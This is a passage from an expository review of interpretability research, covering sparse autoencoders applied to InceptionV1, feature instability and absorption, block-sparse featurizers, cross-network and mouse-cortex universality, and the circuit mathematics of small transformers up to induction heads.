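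Elhage and colleagues also suggested why some neurons still have one clear meaning. A ReLU acts on each neuron separately, which makes features more likely to align with individual neurons, while superposition has the opposite effect. The balance between the two could explain why InceptionV1 contains both clean curve detectors and neurons like 4e:55. Superposition arose in the toy networks through ordinary training, but Elhage and colleagues considered it very unclear how far their results generalize to real networks.

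### How a sparse autoencoder works

If superposition is the cause, the features are still directions, but an analyst can't find them by looking at neurons one at a time. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small separate network that searches for these directions in recorded activations. It approximates each activation vector $x$ as a sum of a few directions from a long list, called a dictionary:

$$x \approx \hat{x} = b + \sum_i f_i(x)\, d_i \qquad\qquad f(x) = \text{ReLU}(W_e x + b_e)$$

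Here $d_i$ is a direction in the dictionary and $f_i(x)$ is the strength of that feature in $x$. The matrix $W_e$ and the constants $b_e$ and $b$ are learned along with the directions. The dictionary usually has several times as many entries as the layer has neurons. Training minimises

$$L = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i(x)$$

The squared error penalises poor reconstruction. The sum, known as an L1 penalty, makes it costly to use features, and $\lambda$ sets the price.

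The toy example shows why a penalty is necessary. The activations (0.5, 0.87) equal $d_1 + d_2$ and also $2d_1 + 2d_2 + d_3$, because the three directions add up to zero. Both descriptions are exact, but the first has a penalty of $2\lambda$ and the second $5\lambda$, so minimizing the penalty selects the first, which uses only the two features present.

To train an SAE, the researcher runs the original network on many inputs, records the activations of one layer and shuffles them. The SAE starts with random directions. For each batch of activations, it calculates the features, reconstructs the activations and adjusts its parameters by gradient descent on the loss. The original network does not change. The researcher then finds out what each direction responds to, using the same tests as for a neuron.

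The L1 penalty makes the SAE underestimate the strength of features. For example, if a feature's true strength is 1 and $\lambda$ is 0.2, the loss $(1-f)^2 + 0.2f$ is smallest at $f = 0.9$, which is 10 percent too low. A penalty that is too strong can also stop features from ever activating. Barez and colleagues report that such dead features can make up 10 to 50 percent of the dictionary in a poorly tuned SAE. One remedy is to restart dead features on examples that the SAE reconstructs badly. The TopK SAE drops the penalty and instead keeps only the $k$ strongest features for each input.

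### Taking the method back to InceptionV1

Much of the research on SAEs has studied language models, where neurons with one clear meaning seem to be rare. The idea behind SAEs is older and comes partly from vision research. In 1996, Olshausen and Field trained a sparse coding algorithm only on natural images, and it learned filters for edges at particular positions and angles, like those in the primary visual cortex.

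*The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (Gorton, 2024) applied sparse autoencoders (SAEs) to the network where circuit analysis began. An SAE needs only activation vectors. A language model has one for each token, and a convolutional network has one for each position in the image. The same dictionary can be used at every position because the network applies the same weights at each one.

Gorton trained SAEs on InceptionV1's first five layers, up to mixed3b. Each SAE processed 5 billion activations, counting repeats, taken from ten positions in each ImageNet training image. The first layer's dictionary had twice as many features as the layer's activation vectors had dimensions. The ratio was four in the next two layers and eight in the last two.

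Gorton made two changes to save computing power. Most positions in an image, such as those on a plain background, produce small activations, so Gorton sampled positions in proportion to the size of their activations. The later layers consist of parallel branches with different grid sizes. Gorton trained only on the 3×3 branch of mixed3a and the 5×5 branch of mixed3b, assuming that a feature tends to stay within the branch whose grid size suits it best. Earlier work had found most of the curve detectors in the 5×5 branch of mixed3b.

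The version of InceptionV1 in a widely available software library handled one normalisation step slightly differently from the original, which changed the model's behaviour significantly. Gorton corrected this before comparing features with the neurons described in 2020.

Gorton then repeated the OpenAI group's drawn-curve test on the SAE features. Some features closely matched the known curve neurons. Others filled several of the gaps by responding to curves at orientations where no neuron did. The network therefore carries information about these orientations, but in combinations of neurons that the neuron-by-neuron study could not find.

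The SAEs also split neurons that had been hard to interpret. The OpenAI group could not categorize neuron 44 in the second layer. Gorton's SAE divided it into features for brightness gradients at various angles, colour contrast and complex Gabor filters. Neuron 376 in mixed3b, which responds to boundaries and prefers fur on one side, split into a general boundary detector and a detector for fur boundaries at the same angle.

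The most informative case is neuron 359 in mixed3b, which responds to curves facing in two very different directions. The SAE decomposed it mainly into three features: a left curve, a right curve and a double curve that still combined the two. Gorton suspected the double curve was a failure of the SAE and trained two more SAEs with higher L1 penalties. As the penalty rose, the maximum activation of the double-curve feature fell and those of the two single-curve features rose.

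This result fits the suspicion, but it doesn't settle which description the network uses, because a higher penalty favors some descriptions over others regardless of what the later layers do with the activations. To decide between them, an experimenter could remove the left-curve direction and check whether neurons that depend on left curves change while those that depend on right curves do not. Gorton relied on dataset examples, feature visualization and drawn curves, and called the study a "very early report" whose examples seemed representative but were not a systematic test.

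### Different dictionaries from the same activations

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, found that retraining an SAE from a different random start often gives a different dictionary, which shouldn't happen if the SAE recovered the features that a network really uses. When they trained SAEs with about 131,000 features on one layer of the language model Llama 3 8B, changing only the random seed, only 30 percent of the features were shared across seeds. The same problem appeared in several layers of three language models, on two datasets and with several kinds of SAE. Paulo and Belrose concluded that a dictionary is a useful way to break down activations but shouldn't be treated as a complete list of the features a model truly uses.

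SAEs with an L1 penalty were more stable than TopK SAEs in these tests, which is mildly reassuring for Gorton's study, which used an L1 penalty. The three SAEs trained on mixed3b with different penalties also contained comparable curve features. But Gorton did not report how many features recur across seeds, so recurrence could be higher or lower in InceptionV1 than in Llama.

The harm from this instability depends on which features change. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026) estimated the probability that each feature would have a similar counterpart in another training run. The stable features carried most of the information needed to reconstruct the activations and preserve the model's predictions. The unstable ones individually had little effect and mostly responded to rare, superficial patterns in the text.

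Even the unstable features captured some real structure. If a network's activations can point in any direction within a plane, one SAE might place four features at 0, 90, 180 and 270 degrees, and another might place them at 45, 135, 225 and 315 degrees. Both sets span the same plane and can reconstruct every point in it with at most two features, but they share no directions. Gerasimov and colleagues found this pattern in a synthetic model where they knew the true features. The SAEs recovered the right subspace, but the individual directions changed from seed to seed.

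Statisticians call a model identifiable if the data determine its parameters, apart from harmless changes such as renumbering them. Barez and colleagues note that classical dictionary learning is identifiable when the true directions overlap little. When they overlap a lot, different sparse combinations can produce the same activations. Superposition by definition involves some overlap, which is probably unavoidable in large language models. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) conclude that SAE features are underdetermined as mechanisms and suggest that a more stable explanation may exist at the level of subspaces.

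Researchers can still test whether a particular feature affects the network's behaviour. Barez and colleagues recommend checking whether removing the feature eliminates the corresponding behaviour, whether activating it alone produces that behaviour, and whether it affects anything else. These tests can show that the feature is causally important, but not that it comes from the only good way to divide up the activations.

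### Splitting and absorption

The size of the dictionary also affects which features an SAE finds. In a larger dictionary, a feature often splits into several narrower ones. Barez and colleagues give the example of a "bank" feature that becomes separate features for investment banks and river banks, which is helpful because the original mixed two meanings. In other cases, a larger dictionary produces fragments that correspond to individual words and reveal little about the concept.

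Absorption is a less visible failure in which a general feature stops responding to some inputs because a more specific feature responds to them instead. Barez and colleagues describe a feature for words starting with S that does not respond to "short" because another feature responds to that word.

The penalty can lead to this. Suppose that the network represents "starts with S" and "short" by perpendicular directions of length 1, and that both are present for the word "short". Using two separate features gives a penalty of $2\lambda$. A single feature with a direction of length 1 halfway between them reproduces the same activations with a strength of $\sqrt{2}$, which gives a penalty of about $1.41\lambda$. The SAE therefore reduces its penalty by learning a feature for "short" that includes starting with S. The general "starts with S" feature then doesn't activate on "short", and an analyst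 who examines only the words that activate it may never notice.

The same could happen with neuron 376. If Gorton's general boundary feature does not activate at the edge of a furry animal because the fur-boundary feature has absorbed that case, then "general" is the wrong description. One could test this by training a simple classifier to detect boundaries of every kind from the activations, then looking for images where the classifier responds but the SAE feature does not.

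### Curves as one continuous feature

Splitting is especially likely when a property varies continuously, as the orientation of a curve does. If the network represents orientation as a point on a circle and an SAE uses one feature at a time to describe it, ten evenly spaced features leave some orientations 18 degrees from the nearest feature. For those orientations, the SAE fails to reconstruct about 10 percent of the squared length of the activations. With 20 features, this worst-case error falls to about 2 percent. An SAE with a larger dictionary can therefore reduce its error by adding curve detectors, regardless of how many a person would count. By this argument, Gorton's additional detectors reflect real information in the network, but their number may depend on the dictionary.

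Goodfire's *Can SAEs Capture Neural Geometry?* uses tests on artificial data to describe several ways an SAE can represent such a curved shape. In "shattering", each small part of the shape gets its own feature. In "compact capture", a few shared features act as coordinates for the whole shape. Real networks mostly showed an intermediate pattern called "dilution", in which features cover overlapping regions of different sizes. For example, one feature in a language model responded to cold weather and another to extreme heat, although both belonged to a continuous representation of temperature.

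Goodfire, a company that develops and sells interpretability tools, proposed block-sparse featurizers as an alternative in 2026. Where an SAE assigns one direction and one number to each feature, a block-sparse featurizer assigns a block of $b$ directions $D_g$ and a list of $b$ numbers $z_g$:

$$x \approx \sum_{g \in S} z_g D_g$$

Here $S$ is the small set of blocks that are active for an input. In the simplest version, a linear encoder calculates $z_g$ for every block, and the featurizer keeps the $k$ blocks with the longest $z_g$ and sets the rest to zero. Training minimises the reconstruction error. The length of $z_g$ measures how strongly the feature is present, and its direction gives the version of the feature, such as the orientation of a curve. With $b = 1$, the method becomes a kind of SAE. With $b = 2$, one block can represent the whole circle in the example above without error.

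*Structuring Sparsity*, Goodfire's paper on the method, first tested it on artificial data built from 128 features, half of them single directions and half curved shapes such as circles and spheres, added four at a time. The researchers measured how much of each feature's variation a single block could reconstruct. The three versions of the method scored between 0.93 and 0.97, where 1 is perfect, while an SAE scored about 0.53 even when it could use as many directions as the feature required. This comparison favours blocks because the researchers built the data to match the assumption behind them.

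For real activations, where the true features are unknown, they counted how many bits it takes to describe an activation to a given accuracy. The description has to specify which features are active, and this takes fewer bits with blocks. Choosing 4 blocks out of 1,000 takes about 35 bits. If each block has three directions, choosing the same 12 directions individually from an SAE's 3,000 takes about 110 bits. However, the description also has to include $b$ numbers for each active block.

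On DINOv3, a vision transformer, blocks of two to four dimensions gave the shortest descriptions in the version that the paper features most. Even when a block could use 16 dimensions, it used about three on average. The evidence for an exact size is weak, because the differences near the minimum were small and the researchers tried only a few sizes. In another version, the best size was between one and three, so sometimes the best choice was an ordinary SAE, which is the same as a block size of one.

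In the InceptionV1 block that covers all curve orientations, a pattern that repeats every 360 degrees as the curve rotates accounted for 59 percent of the variation in activity. Two faster patterns, which repeat every 180 and 120 degrees, accounted for 18 and 12 percent. To check that the method hadn't created the faster patterns, the researchers gave the trained block an artificial input containing only the 360-degree pattern and random noise. Each of the faster patterns then accounted for 0.04 percent.

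In *Uncovering Neural Geometry in Vision Models With Block-Sparse Featurizers*, Fel, Kowal and Byun use the 180-degree pattern to explain why some curve neurons respond in the same way to a curve and to its opposite. The pattern may also explain why neuron 359 responds to both left and right curves, which Gorton treated as two features in superposition. The two explanations predict different responses at intermediate orientations and in other neurons, so researchers could test them against each other. The experiments on InceptionV1 describe patterns in the activations but don't show which ones later layers use.

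The researchers did intervene in SDXL, a model that generates images from text. They found a block for pretzels and set its activity to different points while the model was drawing one, and the pretzel changed smoothly from one shape to another. In DINOv3, they moved an artificial sun around twelve 3D objects and found one block that tracked the amount of light and another that tracked the shadows, regardless of the object. The same method therefore ran on a convolutional network, a transformer and an image generator, although all of these results come from the method's developer.

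*Multi-Dimensional Featurizers Yield Fine-Grained Steering and Data Shaping in Robot Foundation Models* (2026) extends the comparison with SAEs to models that control robots, where a block might represent the position of a robot's hand or how far its gripper is open. Goodfire's researchers suspect that blocks would be a poor fit for language or video if applied directly, because representations there may be organised in time or in hierarchies.

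Blocks would also change how an analyst reads a circuit. The weight between two single directions is one number, $n_1 W n_2^T$, but for two blocks of three directions, the same formula gives a table of nine numbers. Rotating the axes within a block changes these numbers without changing what the block can represent, so an individual entry has no fixed meaning. An analyst would have to use properties that rotation doesn't change, such as the overall strength of the connection, or choose axes with a clear interpretation, such as the repeating patterns in the curve block. Gorton and *Structuring Sparsity* transfer the search for features to InceptionV1, but neither retraces the curve circuit with the new features. They leave open whether the weights between those features are as readable as the weights between the original ten neurons.

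## The same visual features in other vision networks

When Olah and colleagues proposed universality in 2020, they showed curve detectors from four convolutional networks: AlexNet, InceptionV1, VGG19 and ResNetV2-50. The same networks also contained a less familiar feature, the high-low frequency detector. Both features also appeared in models trained on Places365, a dataset of scene photographs, and in plain convolutional networks that the group trained from scratch.

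This anecdotal evidence concerns only features. *Zoom In* proposes a stricter test that also covers circuits by requiring the weights between the features to match.

### High-low frequency detectors

A high-low frequency detector responds when one side of its patch of the image contains fine detail and the other side is smooth. InceptionV1 has fifteen such neurons in mixed3a, the layer before the curve detectors. Photographs that activate them typically show a sharp object, such as the tiny feathers on a hummingbird's head, in front of a blurred background. The neurons can also fire at a change of texture within one object, for example where the brushed metal of a music player meets its shiny screen. The OpenAI group had expected to find curve detectors, but not high-low frequency detectors.

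*High-Low Frequency Detectors* (2021) traces how the network builds these neurons. In all fifteen, the strongest weights come from the same two groups of neurons in the layer below, one that responds to fine textures and one that responds to smooth ones. The detectors differ only in the spatial arrangement of these weights, which gives each detector its orientation.

In a toy version, a detector receives input from one fine-texture neuron through grid $H$ and from one smooth-texture neuron through grid $L$:

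$$H=\begin{pmatrix}1&0&-1\\2&0&-2\\1&0&-1\end{pmatrix}\qquad L=\begin{pmatrix}-1&0&1\\-2&0&2\\-1&0&1\end{pmatrix}$$

Suppose each neuron outputs 1 wherever its texture is present and 0 elsewhere. If the left side is fine and the right side smooth, $H$ contributes 1 + 2 + 1 = 4 and $L$ contributes another 4, so the detector outputs 8. The mirror image gives −8, which the ReLU turns into 0. A uniformly fine texture gives 4 − 4 = 0. A border between a smooth black area and a smooth white one also gives 0, although it would strongly activate an edge detector.

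To check that the two groups were real, the researchers factorised the weights. They arranged a detector's weights in a table $W$, with one row for each neuron in the layer below and one column for each position, and approximated it as

$$W \approx c_H s_H^T + c_L s_L^T$$

Each $c$ is a mixture of neurons and each $s$ is a spatial grid. Feature visualization produced a generic fine texture for the first mixture and a smooth one for the second. Tests with drawn textures confirmed that each mixture responds to its own range of frequencies, mostly regardless of the pattern's angle.

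The researchers then found individual neurons of the same kind in AlexNet, InceptionV4 and ResNetV2-50. In these networks and in InceptionV1, the detectors lie between 29 and 33 percent of the way through the layers, and each family covers the full circle of orientations. Factorising the weights in AlexNet, InceptionV3 and ResNetV2-50 again gave one fine and one smooth component, with nearly opposite grids. In InceptionV1, these weights pass through a small number of intermediate neurons, and this bottleneck alone could have produced the clean factors in the original result, but the same factors appeared in models without it.

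This is evidence about circuits, and it meets part of the stricter test. It covers one family of features and one step of its construction, and the researchers judged the resemblance by eye. In InceptionV1, eight of the twenty mixed3b neurons with the strongest connections from these detectors help to detect boundaries, often regardless of which side is the fine one. The researchers did not compare whether later layers of AlexNet use the detectors in the same way. The later cross-model studies discussed below include many more networks, but they compare activations rather than weights, so they do not meet the test either.

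### A possible counterpart in mouse visual cortex

Olah and colleagues wrote that universality would gain extremely strong support if researchers used an artificial network to predict an unknown feature that biologists then found in an animal. Some neuroscientists had told them that high-low frequency detectors might be such a feature. Six years later, *Functional bipartite invariance in mouse primary visual cortex receptive fields* (Ding, Tran and colleagues, 2026) described mouse neurons that resemble these detectors.

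The experiment used a form of feature visualization on living neurons. The researchers could not calculate gradients through a mouse's brain, so they first built a model of the neurons' responses. They showed 5,100 ImageNet photographs to awake mice while recording thousands of neurons in the primary visual cortex, the first stage of visual processing in the cortex. Overnight, they trained convolutional networks to predict each neuron's response. The median correlation between predicted and actual responses to new images was 0.71, after correction for noise in the recordings.

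The researchers used gradients through this model to generate the most exciting image for each neuron. They then generated 20 images that were as different from one another as possible, while keeping the predicted response to each at 85 percent of the maximum or higher. The next day, they showed the images to the same mice. The 20 varied images produced on average 75 percent of the response to the most exciting one, somewhat below the prediction. Randomly altered versions of the most exciting image excited the neurons much less, even though they differed from it less than the 20 varied images did.

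For many neurons, one part of the patch contained the same pattern in all the varied images, while the other part could contain any piece of a certain texture. To test this, the researchers assembled new images from a fixed pattern and random pieces of texture. In live mice, these images produced 86 percent of the response to the varied images. Images that filled the whole patch with texture produced 31 percent.

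In about three quarters of the neurons, the textured part contained finer detail than the fixed part, which links these neurons to high-low frequency detectors. The researchers also replaced the bird and the background in bird photographs with stripes and ran the images through the model. Of the neurons, 99 percent responded most strongly to an image with a boundary in it. For 39 percent, the two sides of that boundary differed only in the fineness of the stripes, and for another 38 percent they differed in both fineness and angle.

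These results support the prediction only in part. The stripe tests used the predictive model, not the animals. In natural images, the fineness of detail in either part was only weakly related to the predicted response, with median correlations of −0.14 for the fixed part and 0.09 for the textured part. The mouse neurons are also more selective than their supposed counterparts in InceptionV1, which draw on general measures of fine and smooth texture. Replacing a mouse neuron's preferred texture with one that suited another neuron cut its response to 74 percent.

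In their discussion, Ding and colleagues write that the feature "may be" common to biological and artificial systems, though they did not compare the mouse neurons directly with units in an artificial network. In the abstract of their earlier preprint, *Bipartite invariance in mouse primary visual cortex* (2025), they went further and suggested that "universal visual representations" govern both, but they left this out of the published abstract.

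The study also used a map of the physical connections between some of the neurons. In the map's 706 connected pairs, the receiving neurons tended to tolerate more variation in the image than the neurons that fed them. This does not show that the mouse builds its detectors from a fine and a smooth component. The mouse's features resemble those in InceptionV1, but whether the circuits behind them are also similar has not been tested.

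### Matching neurons in convolutional networks and transformers

AlexNet and ResNet are convolutional networks like InceptionV1, which could be why they learn the same features. Vision transformers are a harder test of whether these features recur across architectures, because they have no fixed grid of weights linking neurons at neighbouring positions. They cut the image into patches and represent each one as a vector. Attention layers move information between patches, and MLP layers, which consist of ordinary neurons, process each patch separately.

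*Rosetta Neurons* (2023) describes a search for shared neurons in eight models. Three were versions of the convolutional network ResNet50, one trained with class labels, one with captions and one without labels. Two were vision transformers, DINO-ViT and MAE, and three were image generators. The researchers used a generator to produce 1,600 images and ran them through the other models. They mapped each neuron's activation across each image and stretched the maps to a common size. They then calculated the Pearson correlation between pairs of neurons over all images and positions. The correlation is 1 when two activations rise and fall exactly together and about 0 when they are unrelated.

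They kept a pair only if each neuron was among the other's five closest matches. To find concepts common to all the models in a comparison, they kept the generator's neurons that had a partner in every other model, then merged near-duplicates. This typically left about 50 concepts, including object contours, shading, skin tone, heads and hands.

The fur and dog detectors from *Zoom In* show how a high correlation can mislead. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 photographs show dogs and another 20 show other furry animals. A fur detector that fires on all 120 and a dog detector that fires only on the 100 differ only on the 20 photographs of other animals, so their correlation is 0.90. If one model has only the fur detector and the other only the dog detector, each could easily be the other's closest match.

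The choice of images therefore matters a lot. *Rosetta Neurons* presents separate dictionaries for single ImageNet classes, such as the tench, a fish that people often hold up for the camera. In such a narrow set, hands, skin tone and fish will often appear together. As a partial remedy, the researchers used the generator to create images that activate a matched pair. In one case, these images showed that the shared concept was the colour red, although the photographs might suggest a hat. Feature visualization provides the same check within a single network.

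Matching individual neurons also misses features that a network spreads over several of them. Dravid, Bahri and colleagues (2026), in *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale*, measured how the number of matches changes with model size. All their models were transformers, so the results say nothing about convolution. In vision, they paired recognition models of 80 million to 5 billion parameters with image generators of similar size, and required each neuron to be the other's single closest match. The number of shared neurons followed

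$$|R| = c\,x^{\alpha}$$

where $x$ is the number of neurons and $\alpha$ was between about 0.5 and 0.7. With $\alpha = 0.6$, a model with ten times as many neurons has about four times as many shared ones, so the shared fraction falls by 60 percent. Untrained networks produced very few matches, which suggests that the procedure does not create them by itself.

The smallest vision models in that study had about 40,000 neurons. The 50 concepts in *Rosetta Neurons* seem few by comparison, although each concept can include several neurons and had to appear in every model. Dravid and colleagues attribute the falling fraction to superposition. In their account, networks represent the most useful features with dedicated neurons, which makes these features easy to match, and mix the remaining features in ways that differ between networks. If so, two networks could share many features that comparing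 neurons would miss.

### Matching features with sparse autoencoders

Sparse autoencoders offer a way around this problem, since they look for directions instead of neurons. *Universal Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) proposes a single list of concept strengths $Z$ for several models. Each model $j$ has its own decoder $D^{(j)}$, which turns the shared list into an approximation of that model's activations:

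$$\hat{A}^{(j)} = Z D^{(j)}$$

With a shared list of concepts, a concept can have a different direction in each model but the same strength for a given image. This makes the models easy to compare, but it assumes part of what a test of universality should establish. A concept might matter a lot in one model and hardly at all in another, so researchers have to measure its contribution to each. The list could also pair a fur direction in one model with a dog direction in another, because the two are active on nearly the same images.

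Training a separate autoencoder for each network avoids that assumption, but the features still have to be matched between networks. *SALVE* (2025) applied the same method to ResNet-18, a convolutional network, and ViT-B/16, a vision transformer. Both gave sparse features specific to particular classes, such as churches and English springer spaniels, and the paper calls the two sets analogous. This is good evidence that the method transfers but weak evidence that the findings do, because two networks that sort pictures into the same classes are likely to have features for those classes even if they compute them differently.

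Features can also be harder to interpret in a transformer. Most explanations of autoencoder features rely on the images or patches that activate them most, and *Causal Interpretation of Sparse Autoencoder Features in Vision* (2025) warns that this may fail when a feature is not tied to one place in the image. Attention can carry information across an image, so the patch where a feature is active may not contain what activated it. This could also hide matches between networks. If a dog's ear activates a feature at the ear in a convolutional network but somewhere else in a transformer, the two activation maps will have a low correlation even though both networks have detected the ear.

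### Circuits for single categories in AlexNet

Comparing circuits across many networks by hand would take too long, so researchers need to extract them automatically. Andrade and Konkle (2025), in *Isolating sparse, category-computing circuits in deep neural networks*, extended the pruning method that had found separate subcircuits for the arcs of a circle, and used it to look for the connections behind each of AlexNet's 1,000 output categories.

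Their method scores every connection for each category. It multiplies the signal passing through the connection by the gradient of the category's output with respect to that signal, then averages the result over several images. As few as four images per category gave a stable ranking. The method then sets the lowest-scoring weights to zero, first in the fully connected layers and then in the convolutional ones.

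To decide when to stop pruning, Andrade and Konkle combined the pruned circuit's output for one category with the original outputs for the other 999. They measured how often the network correctly chose that category, subtracted a penalty for false alarms, and stopped when this score fell below a threshold. On new images, the circuits scored 47.5 percent on average, compared with 52.3 percent for the full network. Their average sparsity was 45.3 percent, so roughly half the weights remained, whether that figure refers to weights removed or kept.

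Andrade, Alvarez and Konkle (2025) report far smaller circuits in a conference poster from the same project, *Dissecting sparse circuits to high-level visual categories in deep neural networks*. A median of 5 percent of connections was enough to reach 85 percent of the full network's score. The lower target and the use of medians may explain some of the difference, but probably not all of it. The size of a "category circuit" seems to depend heavily on the details of the procedure.

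The poster also reports that pruning often improved the score. At its peak, with a median of 13.3 percent of connections left, the score was 188 percent of the full network's. Andrade and colleagues suspect that the full network uses inhibition to settle conflicts between competing pathways, and that pruning removes this inhibition. For example, deleting the weight of −2 from fur in the first section's toy car neuron would make it fire for a car with a dog in front. That answer is correct, but the circuit would no longer be the one the network runs. A high score therefore shows that the remaining connections can recognise the category, but not that they reproduce the original computation.

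Both studies found that the overlap between circuits varied widely. In the poster, some pairs of categories shared less than 1 percent of their circuitry and others more than 99 percent. These comparisons are all within AlexNet. A connection in AlexNet has no predefined counterpart in ResNet, so researchers would first have to match the features at both ends of the connection before comparing the weights.

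## Induction heads in small transformers

InceptionV1 and AlexNet differ in size and layout, but both connect neurons with fixed weights. Transformers work differently enough that circuit analysis needed new mathematics, which Elhage, Nanda, Olah and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic developed in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (2021). They studied transformers with at most two layers, compared with 96 in the language model GPT-3, and left out the MLP layers that make up most of a normal model. In the two-layer models, they found a circuit that continues a repeated passage of text, and they traced how it works from the weights.

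### How a transformer predicts the next token

A language model divides text into tokens from a fixed vocabulary of, for example, 50,000 entries. The name "Ralph" may be one token after a space but two, "R" and "alph", without one. The model turns each token into a vector called its embedding. The embedding is $W_E t$, where $W_E$ is the embedding matrix and $t$ is a list of 50,000 numbers, all zero except for a 1 that marks the token. In most of the models that Elhage and colleagues trained, the embedding has 768 numbers.

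Each layer then calculates a vector from this one and adds the result to it. The running sum is the residual stream, and every position in the text has its own. A standard transformer alternates attention layers, whose heads move information from earlier positions to later ones, with MLP layers, which process each position separately. After the last layer, the model multiplies the residual stream by the unembedding matrix $W_U$ to get one score, called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary. Softmax turns the logits into probabilities by raising $e$ to the power of each logit and dividing by the sum of these powers.

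### Why the vision method did not carry over

Feature visualization has to adjust its input in small steps. This is impossible with tokens, because the vocabulary has no entry a hundredth of the way from "cat" to "dog". An experimenter can adjust the embedding vector instead, but the result usually matches no token, so it can't be read as text.

Attention also recomputes the link between two positions for every text, so a link that is strong in one sentence may be absent from another. An analyst therefore can't draw these links as a fixed grid of weights, as in InceptionV1.

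The residual stream, finally, has no neurons to study one at a time. Every layer takes its input from the stream by multiplying it by some matrix $W_{\text{in}}$, and adds its output through some matrix $W_{\text{out}}$. Suppose someone rotates the whole space with a matrix $R$, replacing each $W_{\text{out}}$ with $R\,W_{\text{out}}$ and each $W_{\text{in}}$ with $W_{\text{in}}R^T$. The connection between two layers stays the same:

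$$W_{\text{in}} R^T R\, W_{\text{out}} = W_{\text{in}} W_{\text{out}}$$

Rotating the residual stream and adjusting the model's weights to match changes all 768 numbers at each position but not the model's predictions. It is therefore pointless to ask what the 212th number responds to. Elhage and colleagues say that the residual stream has no privileged basis. The layers of InceptionV1 do have one, because a ReLU acts on each neuron separately and would give different results after a rotation.

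An MLP layer typically has four times as many neurons as the residual stream has dimensions, so halfway through a 50-layer model, the neurons that have added to the stream outnumber its dimensions by 100 to 1. Elhage and colleagues expected this to make the stream's vector unusually hard to interpret, so they studied the weights between layers instead. Layers only add to the stream, so multiplying the output matrix of one layer by the input matrix of any later layer gives the weights that effectively connect the two. Doing the same in InceptionV1 requires ignoring the ReLUs between layers, and this can hide real connections. In a transformer without MLP layers, the product is exact apart from a rescaling step called layer normalisation.

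### Where a head looks and what it copies

At each position, an attention head computes three short vectors from the residual stream $x$: a query $W_Q x$, a key $W_K x$ and a value $W_V x$. The head scores each earlier position $j$ by taking the dot product of the query at position $i$ and the key at $j$. A softmax turns these scores into fractions $A_{ij}$ that add up to 1 and determine how much position $i$ takes from each position $j$. The head weights the values by these fractions, sums them, multiplies the sum by a matrix $W_O$, and adds the result to the residual stream at position $i$.

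Elhage and colleagues rewrote these steps with only two matrices, $W_{QK} = W_Q^T W_K$ and $W_{OV} = W_O W_V$:

$$A_{ij} = \text{softmax}_j\left(x_i^T W_{QK}\, x_j\right) \qquad\qquad h(x)_i = \sum_{j \le i} A_{ij}\, W_{OV}\, x_j$$

The QK matrix determines which positions the head attends to, and the OV matrix determines what it copies from them, so an analyst can study the two separately. If two later positions give the same fraction of their attention to an earlier one, they receive the same information from it. These two large matrices are used only for analysis, because running a model with them would take far more computation than using the four small ones.

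Only the QK part depends on the input. Researchers can hold it fixed by recording every attention fraction $A_{ij}$ in one run of the model, then reusing those values in a second run on the same text. The logits in the second run are a linear function of the tokens, so for that text the heads behave like ordinary weights.

Elhage and colleagues also show that convolution is a special case of the same formula. A 5×5 kernel is equivalent to 25 heads, each of which always attends to one relative position and uses the kernel's weights at that position as its OV matrix. A few heads in real transformers work this way, such as those that always attend to the previous token. Others don't attend to a fixed relative position, so an analyst has to group a transformer's weights by head instead of by position.

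### Expanding a model into paths

A transformer with no layers embeds a token and immediately unembeds it:

$$\text{logits}_i = W_U W_E\, t_i$$

No information moves between positions, so this model can at best learn how often one token follows another, for example, that "Obama" often follows "Barack".

With one attention layer, the logits are the sum of this direct path and one path through each head $h$. Elhage and colleagues use tensor products to write the formula, but position by position it is

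$$\text{logits}_i = W_U W_E\, t_i + \sum_h \sum_{j \le i} A^h_{ij}\, W_U W^h_{OV} W_E\, t_j$$

Each path begins and ends at tokens, whose meaning is known, so the analyst can skip the search for features that took up much of the work on InceptionV1. For every head, $W_E^T W^h_{QK} W_E$ is a table of the attention scores from each current token to each earlier token, and $W_U W^h_{OV} W_E$ is a table of how much each earlier token raises the logit of each possible next token.

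Together the two tables describe rules that link an earlier token and the current token to a predicted one. For example, when the current token is "R", the head attends to an earlier " Ralph" and raises the logit of "alph", which completes the name. In the main one-layer model, 10 of the 12 heads mostly copied, meaning they raised the logits of the tokens they attended to.

The tables also reveal mistakes. Suppose a head has learned the phrases "keep in mind" and "keep at bay". Its QK table makes both "in" and "at" attend to "keep", and its OV table makes "keep" raise the probability of both "mind" and "bay". The OV table has no access to the current token, so the head also raises the probability of "keep in bay" and "keep at mind". Elhage and colleagues found many errors of this kind in the weights but did not measure how much they worsen the model's predictions.

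With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, each table has 2.5 billion entries. Elhage and colleagues compare their understanding of a one-layer model to understanding a large database. They fully understand how it works, but nobody can hold all its contents in their head.

To summarise a table, they used its eigenvalues. A positive eigenvalue of the OV table means that some combination of tokens raises its own logits, so a head whose eigenvalues are mostly positive copies on average. The test can mislead. For two tokens, the table

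$$\begin{pmatrix}3&-2\\2&-1\end{pmatrix}$$

has no eigenvalue other than 1, yet the −1 means that the second token lowers its own logit. Elhage and colleagues present the test as strong evidence of copying but not proof, and it agreed with what they saw when they inspected the tables.

### Two layers and composition

A second attention layer adds paths that run through two heads:

$$\text{logits}_i = W_U W_E\, t_i + \sum_h \sum_{j} A^h_{ij}\, W_U W^h_{OV} W_E\, t_j + \sum_{h_1,h_2} \sum_{j,k} A^{h_2}_{ij} A^{h_1}_{jk}\, W_U W^{h_2}_{OV} W^{h_1}_{OV} W_E\, t_k$$

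In the middle term, $h$ ranges over the heads of both layers. In the last term, a first-layer head $h_1$ moves information from position $k$ to $j$, and a second-layer head $h_2$ moves it on to $i$. Elhage and colleagues call this V-composition, because the second head's values are computed partly from the first head's output. The pair behaves like one extra head that moves information from $k$ to $i$.

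The more important change is inside $A^{h_2}$, where the formula does not show it. A second-layer head calculates its queries and keys from the residual stream after the first layer has added to it. An earlier head can therefore change the later head's queries (Q-composition) or its keys (K-composition). A one-layer model can score an earlier token only by comparing it with the current one, but with K-composition the score can also depend on the earlier token's neighbours.

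### The induction circuit in numbers

An induction head continues patterns. If a text contains A followed by B and then A again, the head raises the probability of B. It needs K-composition because it has to identify B by the token before it, A.

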